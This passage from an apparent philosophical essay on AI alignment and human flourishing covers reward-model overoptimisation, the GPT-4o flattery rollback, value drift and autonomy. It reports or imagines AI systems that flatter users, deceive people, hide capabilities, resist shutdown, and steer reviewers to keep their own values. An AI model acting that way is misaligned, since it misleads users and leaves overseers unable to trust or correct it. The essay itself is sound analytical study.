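A simple calculation shows how much the harm from an imperfect measure depends on the kind of error it makes. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 plans for the woman, a reward model scores them, and the system chooses the highest-scoring one. Let *V* be a plan's true value, scaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The score is *V* + *X*, where *X* is an error independent of *V*.

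If both are normally distributed, with standard deviations *s*<sub>V</sub> and *s*<sub>X</sub>, the expected true value of a plan with score *u* is:

*u* × *s*<sub>V</sub>² / (*s*<sub>V</sub>² + *s*<sub>X</sub>²)

When the two spreads are equal, this is half the score. The highest of 1,000 scores is typically about 4.5, so the chosen plan's true value averages about 2.3. With perfect scores, the system would have found a plan worth about 3.2. The actual gain is therefore half the apparent gain, but still about 70% of what was available.

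The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. The table includes errors from a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, scaled so that half of them fall within 0.67 of zero, as half of the normal errors do. The table reports median top scores and average true values.

| Error in the scores | Top score | True value of the top-scoring plan | True value of a random plan from the top 10% |
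| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Normal | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Heavy-tailed | 310 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring plan almost always has an enormous error, so its true value is barely higher than a random plan's. The system does much better if it optimises less and picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans. Gabriel mentions a similar idea, the "quantilizer", which is roughly indifferent between the options in a top tier. It gives up some value when errors are normally distributed in exchange for protection against heavy-tailed ones.

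In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove related results for training that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. If the errors in the reward are light-tailed, weakening the penalty allows the best trained models to reach any level of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in the reward models they measured seemed light-tailed, but they warn that the errors in future sources of reward may not be.

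A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that the paper grew out of, objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up no better than before is hardly a disaster. That is true of a chatbot whose extra training achieves nothing, but it is less reassuring for a system that can change a great deal. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish the value of deploying no system from that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far worse. If a system rearranged the woman's savings, job and housing without regard to what she cared about, it would undo years of her work.

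Another reader objected that real errors are not independent of the options. A dishonest plan may score highly because its author knows how to persuade the judge, and a more powerful search will find more plans like that. Even honest errors can lead to worse choices when they depend on a plan's true value. In an example adapted from the same discussion, the scores are exactly right for plans that are unusually good or bad, but have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for plans within 1 of the average. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans then has an average true value of about 0.4. If every plan had errors of that size, the figure would be about 1.4. The more accurate scores lead to a worse choice because excellent plans no longer benefit from lucky errors, so ordinary plans that do can outscore them.

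### Overoptimisation in trained models

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far developers can optimise against a trained reward model before the results get worse. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimised answers against the proxies and scored them with the gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the results: the gold score rose at a slowing rate and then fell, while the proxy's score was still rising.

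Here *K* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the average of ln(π/π₀), which developers penalise in training. For choosing the best of *N* answers, the usual formula is *K* = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which gives about 5.9 for *N* = 1,000.

Aouad and colleagues wanted to know how the best achievable result depends on the amount of feedback. They prove that, if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain cannot exceed

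σ √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Moving further from the starting model therefore stops helping unless there is enough feedback to guide it. With plenty of feedback and a *K* of 5.9, the limit is about 3.4σ, slightly above the 3.2 that perfect scores gave in the example of the 1,000 plans.

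They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), although ln *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences.

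Under either formula, extra feedback brings rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. This suggests that collecting more ratings is a poor way to reach perfect agreement. But the proxies still improved the answers, which counts against the idea that an approximation must be exact to be useful.

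The experiment has important limits. The gold model is another AI model, so a similar model may learn its preferences more easily than a wise person's. The researchers could also see where the gold score peaked. A developer with only the proxy's score would have to keep asking people to check the answers, and those people might not notice when the advice started to get worse.

Other training methods have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, also produces worse results when developers optimise too much.

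### Flattery and deception

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training that limited flattery. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

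If the woman had told such a model that she was about to resign, it might have praised her courage and never asked about her pension. She might well have given the answer a thumbs-up, even though it was bad for her. The same can happen with any system that learns from immediate reactions.

But people recognised the model's flattery without having a complete account of the good life. They complained, and the developer restored the earlier version. This kind of correction can keep an imperfect system useful, as long as people can recognise its errors and the developer is willing to act. A model that flattered more skilfully would be more dangerous, because users might mistake its flattery for good judgement.

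AI systems also fail to meet demands that have little to do with flourishing. In his essay on AI motivations, Carlsmith notes that some models are willing to deceive people, hide what they can do or resist being shut down. The models mostly do so for easily understood goals, such as completing a task.

Being honest and accepting a shutdown are simpler than knowing how someone should live. A system can let people switch it off without knowing whether the woman should move in with her father. Honesty does have hard cases. Quanta Magazine notes that we sometimes want an assistant to temper the truth to protect someone's privacy or safety. But a model misleading its developers about what it has done is not one of those hard cases.

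Such behaviour suggests that alignment can fail because of more basic problems than those P4 describes. A developer that cannot get a model to be honest about its own work has little reason to trust the model with someone's life choices. But these failures don't show that no system can meet such demands, and they aren't evidence for P2, the premise that no algorithm produces judgements about the good life.

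### Lock-in and drift

A system that matches human judgement well today might not match it in thirty years. If developers in 1950 had trained an adviser on the opinions of the time and never changed it, it might still tell every unmarried daughter that she had a duty to look after her father. Errors that nobody noticed during training would stay in the system, and if millions of people relied on its advice, they might be slower to notice those errors.

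Regular updates would allow corrections, but they could also let the system's verdicts drift. People who have taken its advice for years may come to approve of whatever resembles it. If developers then train the next version on those people's ratings, that version will partly learn from the system's own influence on them. Each change could be too small to worry anyone, but if every update independently kept 95% of the verdicts before it, only about 36% of the original verdicts would survive 20 updates unchanged. Some of those changes might be moral progress, and counting them would not show which.

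Keeping the system uncertain about moral questions is one way to reduce the risk of lock-in. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the view that parents have a strong claim on their adult children and 10% to the view that they do not. If it then receives evidence that is four times as likely if the second view is right, the probability of that view rises to about 31%. If that probability had started at zero, no amount of evidence could have raised it.

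People disagree about what counts as evidence on a moral question, though, and whoever selects the evidence can influence the result. A system might shape its own future values by showing reviewers the cases that favour its current ones. Developers could make this harder by recording what caused each change in its values, keeping earlier versions and asking people who do not depend on the system to review it.

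A system that may be wrong also has a reason to prefer steps that people can reverse. It can suggest that the woman take two months of unpaid leave before resigning, to find out what living near her father is like. On a larger scale, developers could forbid any update that makes it harder for people to reject the next one. That rule would not settle how anyone should live, and it would work only if people kept judging the system's advice for themselves.

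## Whether a good life can be supplied by someone or something else

People who judge a system's advice for themselves can catch its mistakes. Some philosophers think that judging for oneself is also part of living well, so people would lose something by giving it up even if the system never made a mistake. Critics of AI who take this view can drop P2, the premise that no algorithm produces judgements about the good life.

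### An argument that grants machines good judgement

The argument has two premises:

- A1. Living well consists partly in using one's own practical wisdom to decide how to live.
- A2. People who act on someone else's judgement without seeing the reasons for it are not using their own practical wisdom.
- Conclusion. So a life run entirely in this way lacks part of what makes a life good, even if every judgement is right.

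Neither premise is about algorithms. Both could be true even if a computer judged every case perfectly, so the argument does not need P2, and the halting problem and Rice's theorem have no bearing on it. It would apply equally to someone who obeyed a wise aunt in everything. Similarly, if a friend reads you all the answers to a crossword, you will have a correct grid, but you won't have solved the puzzle.

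The conclusion also does not imply that alignment is impossible, because an aligned system could recognise that some decisions should be the user's own. A1 includes the word "partly", so it is consistent with other people and machines supplying much of what a good life needs, such as medicine and a warm house.

Suppose the woman with the ailing father describes her situation to a system that is never wrong. It tells her to take two months of unpaid leave and to rent a room ten minutes from her father's house instead of sleeping in his spare room. She does this without asking why. Her father gets the help he needs, they quarrel less than usual, and she keeps her job.

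One problem is that she does not know the rented room gives her somewhere to go when he becomes demanding, so she might give it up to save money. This problem is only practical, because a system that was always available could warn her against giving it up.

She would lose something else however good the system was. If her father asks why she came, she can't tell him that she weighed his needs against her own life and decided to put him first for a while. She may have consulted the system because she loves him, which matters, but she never made that decision herself. Aristotle thought that people act virtuously only if they know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake.

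Most of this loss would disappear if the system explained its reasons and she came to see them for herself, as she might when a good friend points out something she had missed. The loss also depends on the decision. She loses nothing important by relying on the system to tell her which pension form to fill in.

We can test A1 by imagining two women whose lives look identical from outside, though one made her own decisions and the other followed instructions. If the first woman's life went better for her, A1 is true. People who think that only pleasure and pain matter will deny that it did. Our intuitions may also mislead us, because it is hard to imagine a system that never fails, and we may be reacting to the risk of failure.

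Someone who accepts A1 can still think that some losses outweigh the value of using one's own judgement. A woman who decides alone and loses her job, her savings and her father's affection has probably not lived better than one who followed good advice.

### Participation and authorship

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) criticises a view he finds in Stuart Russell's work, that the right thing to do is whatever best satisfies human preferences. His alternative recognises many separate values and gives weight to how people reach decisions as well as the results.

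He compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. Patients mainly want an accurate diagnosis and may not care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge would lose something even if the sentence was less biased than a human judge's. The robot does not share in human solidarity, and nobody can hold it accountable as they could a person.

This example supports the general idea that a good result isn't all that matters, but it concerns what a court owes a defendant. Defendants do not sentence themselves in either case, so the example does not directly support A1.

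Tasioulas comes closer to A1 when he discusses well-being. He thinks well-being consists mainly in successfully engaging in valuable pursuits, which nobody can do passively. If it were just pleasure or satisfied preferences, a government could provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He also doubts that a universal basic income could by itself make up for large-scale job losses, because people would receive the money without doing anything.

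However, the woman who follows the system's advice is still active. She drives her father to hospital, cooks for him and sits with him in the evenings. A violinist in an orchestra is also fully engaged, although the composer chose the notes and the conductor sets the tempo. The value of participation therefore supports A1 only if deciding how to live is itself one of the valuable pursuits. Tasioulas gives a reason to think it is, at least when no option is best. He says people express and develop their tastes and characters by choosing in such cases. Ruth Chang's account of commitment supports a similar conclusion.

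Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* applies the idea of self-direction to AI more broadly, asking whether a person can flourish through optimisation from outside. The title comes from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* that human nature is not a machine to build after a model but a tree that has to grow by its own inward forces. The institute uses the phrase "autocomplete for life" for a future in which AI systems make all our decisions. The writer thinks such a life might be pleasant but would not be ours in the sense that matters.

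The writer also objects to learning values from behaviour, because what we do shows who we have been and may not show who we are trying to become. A woman who has always given in to her father may be trying to stop, and a system that learned from her past choices would make it easier for her to keep giving in.

The writer accepts that tools can support self-direction, but distinguishes help that extends a person's deliberation, such as a map, from help that replaces it, such as a chatbot that makes the decision. The distinction is useful, but whether a tool extends or replaces deliberation depends on how people use it as well as on what it is. A driver who obeys a satnav has stopped choosing the route, while a chatbot might ask the woman a question that she thinks about for a week.

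The essay's conclusion that optimising flourishing from outside is a "non-starter" is too strong. A piano teacher can't practise for her pupil, but she can choose pieces that make him want to practise. Similarly, a system could make the woman more likely to decide for herself, and to decide well, even though it could not do the deciding for her.

### Whether judgement weakens without use

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that people will lose their practical wisdom if machines take over the decisions that exercise it. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang 2026), a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal, reconstructs their argument from Aristotle as follows. The distinctive function of human beings is to reason well, which includes using practical wisdom. Reasoning well over a long period builds the virtues, and exercising them is part of happiness. So when AI takes over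 hiring, loan assessment or resource allocation, it deprives people of an activity through which they become and remain good.

This argument combines A1 with the prediction that people who judge less will become worse at judging. Someone who rejects A1 could still accept the prediction and worry about it, because people will sometimes need good judgement when no machine is available.

The case of Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, shows that one of the two claims can be true without the other. Forer gave a man less than a year in jail for robbing a taxi driver with a toy gun, although the minimum sentence was two years. He had lost his job and panicked about feeding his family. A higher court insisted on the minimum, so Forer imposed it and then resigned because the rules no longer let her use her judgement. Nothing suggests that her judgement had deteriorated.

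Recent experiments provide some evidence for the prediction. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) includes a study of 853 people who could not choose whether to see an AI's advice. When no money was at stake, people without the advice suspended judgement 35% of the time, compared with 1% for people who saw it. When money was at stake, the rate among people who saw the advice rose only to 7%.

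This matters for practical wisdom, which includes recognising when one does not yet know enough to decide. But the study measured what people did while they had the advice, and they might have gone back to saying "I don't know" as soon as it was gone.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) concludes that an AI's stated reasons can shape people's moral judgements by making the AI seem unbiased and "ethically literate", and that people may then bypass their own feelings and experience. This paper also addresses influence rather than lasting loss.

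The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, describes a study of colonoscopies before and after doctors had worked with AI assistance. Continued exposure to the AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability to do the task. However, this before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload.

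*Brainrot* also describes a trial with almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which those with access to generative AI did better on data science tasks. We can't tell from this result what they had learned, because someone can do well with help and be no better at the task without it.

None of these experiments tests whether people who take AI advice about their own lives get worse at running them. The colonoscopy study makes this plausible, since Aristotle thought practical wisdom, like a doctor's skill, comes from experience of particular cases. But a doctor may perform several colonoscopies a day, while few people decide more than once whether to leave a job to care for a parent. Most of our practice must come from small decisions, such as how to answer an irritable text message. If disuse weakens judgement, handing hundreds of these to an AI may do more damage than asking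 its advice about the large ones.

Yang thinks that Eisikovits and Feldman overestimate how much people will hand over to machines. Yang argues that a machine cannot be morally responsible for a decision, partly because seeing what matters morally requires feelings such as fear, pity and shame, so people will remain responsible and have a reason to keep deliberating. Responsibility does give them a reason, but people do not always act on their reasons. The woman could accept full responsibility for a decision and still spend only four seconds on it.

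### Flourishing within practices

*After Orthogonality*, Peli Grietzer's essay in The Gradient, gives a more detailed account of why nobody can simply deliver a good life. Grietzer argues that rational people fit their actions to practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art, rather than directing them at final goals. A practice includes actions and habits, the standards for judging them and the resources they require. When a practice goes well, it sustains and develops itself.

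Grietzer begins with a puzzle about the purpose of the activities in a good life. Friends talk honestly in the hope of becoming closer, so their talk is not just a valuable ritual. But honest talk is also a large part of what friendship is, so it is not just a means to friendship either. Grietzer's solution is that people in a practice promote it by doing it well, which he sums up as "promote x x-ingly".

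His main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Mathematicians value elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems, but Tao thinks the best work also belongs to a larger story. It builds on earlier good mathematics and leads to more, often of a different kind. An elegant proof may suggest a new theory, which may then solve an old problem. Tao takes this as a sign that a single quality of good mathematics may lie behind the separate ones.

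Grietzer generalises this into a condition that a practice must meet. Among the actions that belong to the practice, the most excellent must also be roughly the best at producing future excellence. A mathematician who wants mathematics to thrive can then usually just do the best mathematics she can. Grietzer admits there are odd exceptions. If a billionaire promised mathematical research 100 billion dollars if a famous mathematician did some long division by hand, the division would help mathematics enormously without being good mathematics.

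This leads to what he calls a "type mismatch" between human flourishing and an AI that maximises a quantity. Such an AI would treat mathematics as a total to increase by any available means. Scientists who cared only about how many people believed the truth might spread it by fraud, bribery and threats, and would soon ruin the institutions that let people find out what is true. Scientists can work together because they mostly try to influence science by doing good science.

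The total may not make sense outside the practice. If Aristotle's work is among the greatest in philosophy, should we fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece so that his work is written again and again? Grietzer thinks this question has only arbitrary answers, and that someone trying to do good philosophy never needs to ask it.

The woman's relationship with her father is a more ordinary example. A system that maximised their closeness might tell each flattering lies about the other, or arrange a small crisis to bring them together. Its measure of closeness could rise, but they would not be close in the way either wanted.

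AI systems would usually support human practices from outside, as a couples' therapist supports a marriage without being part of it. Grietzer thinks such support has standards of its own. But a therapist devoted only to one couple might harm everyone else. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist on Mars that strips the Earth for computing power to help its clients. So he wants AI systems to treat qualities such as kindness and honesty as practices that apply to everything they do.

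He sketches how an agent could value honesty in this way. Its score for an action *a* would be:

*f*(honesty of *a*) + *g*(expected honesty of its later actions)

Both functions have an upper limit, and *g*'s is lower. Suppose *f* can add at most 10 points and *g* at most 3, and the woman asks the system whether her plan is sensible.

| Answer | Honesty now | Honesty later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
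| Blunt criticism that ends the conversation | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Gentler criticism that keeps her talking | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| A lie that keeps her talking for years | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The system chooses the gentler criticism. It never chooses the lie, because no amount of future honesty can add more than 3 points. Unlike a system with only a rule against lying, it also has a reason to become more honest.

Grietzer also outlines how developers might train this. A language model would rate how honest or kind each action was, and training would reward high ratings, with a limit on the total. This would work only if what the system learned carried over to new situations, and if the system could become more capable without becoming less kind. He compares this with an engineering manager who becomes more effective without becoming ruthless. The better-trained model could then help produce better ratings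 for the next round.

This proposal is untested, and much depends on whether kindness tends to produce more kindness. Flattery also sustains itself, since people who enjoy it come back for more. Grietzer acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" spread in a similar way, so a practice can sustain itself without being good. The ratings must therefore distinguish kindness from flattery, which is a familiar problem for reward models.

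His argument also doesn't support P2. The mismatch is between practices and one kind of goal, and the formula for honesty is easy to compute once someone supplies the ratings. He expects that AI systems could learn to take part in practices or support them.

### Advisers people already have

People rely on friends, teachers, doctors and therapists, and few would say this stops them from flourishing. *Positive Alignment* compares a good AI system to a lawyer or doctor, whose expertise helps people while leaving the final choice to them. The paper calls this "scaffolded autonomy".

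A1 and A2 allow for this. A woman uses her own practical wisdom when she chooses which friend to ask, listens to her, asks questions and rejects half of what she hears. A good friend may also improve her judgement by teaching her to notice when her father's requests become a way of controlling her.

The comparison with a friend is less reassuring about how much help people might use. The woman's friend is sometimes at work or asleep, she gets bored with the subject, and other friends disagree with her, so the woman still has plenty to decide. A chatbot is available at any hour for every question, including what to write in a birthday card, so human friendship doesn't show what happens to people who can get good advice on everything.

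VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, want AI systems to direct people to one another more often. They think an answer to a question about mental health or the meaning of life could suggest talking to a parent, friend, teacher or counsellor. They also describe AI that builds skills, such as programs that help autistic children with social interaction or help students discuss disagreements civilly, but they think these programs should lead to conversations with people and not replace them. They recommend randomised trials of how particular products affect flourishing, which would be better evidence than comparing the products with friends.

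### What supporters of growth have tested

*Positive Alignment* proposes systems that support people's long-term growth and respect different ideas of the good life. Some of its proposals build on approaches researchers have already tried, but others are still only plans.

| Proposal | Progress described in the paper |
| --- | --- |
| Involve the public in writing a model's principles | About 1,000 people helped to write a set, and a model trained on it showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks |
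| Connect a general model to small models of different communities' views | Researchers have built a system of this kind |
| Track how AI use changes people's autonomy and skills over time | Current flourishing benchmarks mostly score single answers |
| Teach models when to disagree, defer or step back | A goal for future training |
| Let people choose values for a model from competing suppliers | A possible institution, not yet tried at scale |

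The paper also reports that one group of researchers found standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like the spread of human opinion. Systems trained this way may therefore need changes before they can support many ideas of the good life.

The tests of public participation are useful, but they concern whose values a model follows. A model could follow principles everyone had agreed on and still leave its users unable to decide anything alone. The proposals about skill and autonomy matter most for A1, but they are untested. The paper suggests measuring whether a system helps someone finish a task while also building the skills to do it without help later. For the woman, a test might be how she handled her father's next demand without consulting the system.

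### Knowing when to hold back

A system that supports her judgement needs a way to decide when to withhold an answer. If her father has fallen and she asks what to do, it should tell her at once, but if she asks for the fourteenth time this week whether to return his call, it might do better to ask what she thinks. The right amount of help depends on her mood, her experience and what is at stake, much as the right amount of food in Aristotle's example depends on the wrestler. Deciding how much to help therefore seems to take practical wisdom, and a critic can bring back P2 by claiming that no algorithm could have it.

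But this critic began by granting that machines might judge well how someone should live. If a system can judge whether the woman should leave her job, we need a reason to think it could not judge whether she should work out the answer herself. Without one, P2 is no more plausible here than before. In practice, systems will make mistakes about when to help, as teachers and parents do.

Ordinary ratings would be a poor way to teach a system to hold back. People tend to like quick answers, and someone who wanted one may give a thumbs-down to a question that would have helped her more. Chatbots learn to flatter in a similar way. Developers would need to find out how people later managed without help, which takes much longer than collecting ratings.

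A1 also raises a difficulty that better training would not remove. If the system withholds an answer because it judges that the woman should decide for herself, it still makes a decision about her life without asking her. *Positive Alignment* recognises the danger of paternalism but leaves open when a user's long-term good would justify a system in resisting what she wants.

The woman could settle some of this in advance. She might tell the system to answer questions about pensions directly, but to ask her questions about her father before giving advice about him, and to ignore both instructions in an emergency. She might choose badly, or change the settings whenever thinking became uncomfortable. But she would be using her own judgement about when to rely on someone else's, as she already does when she decides whether to ring her friend.
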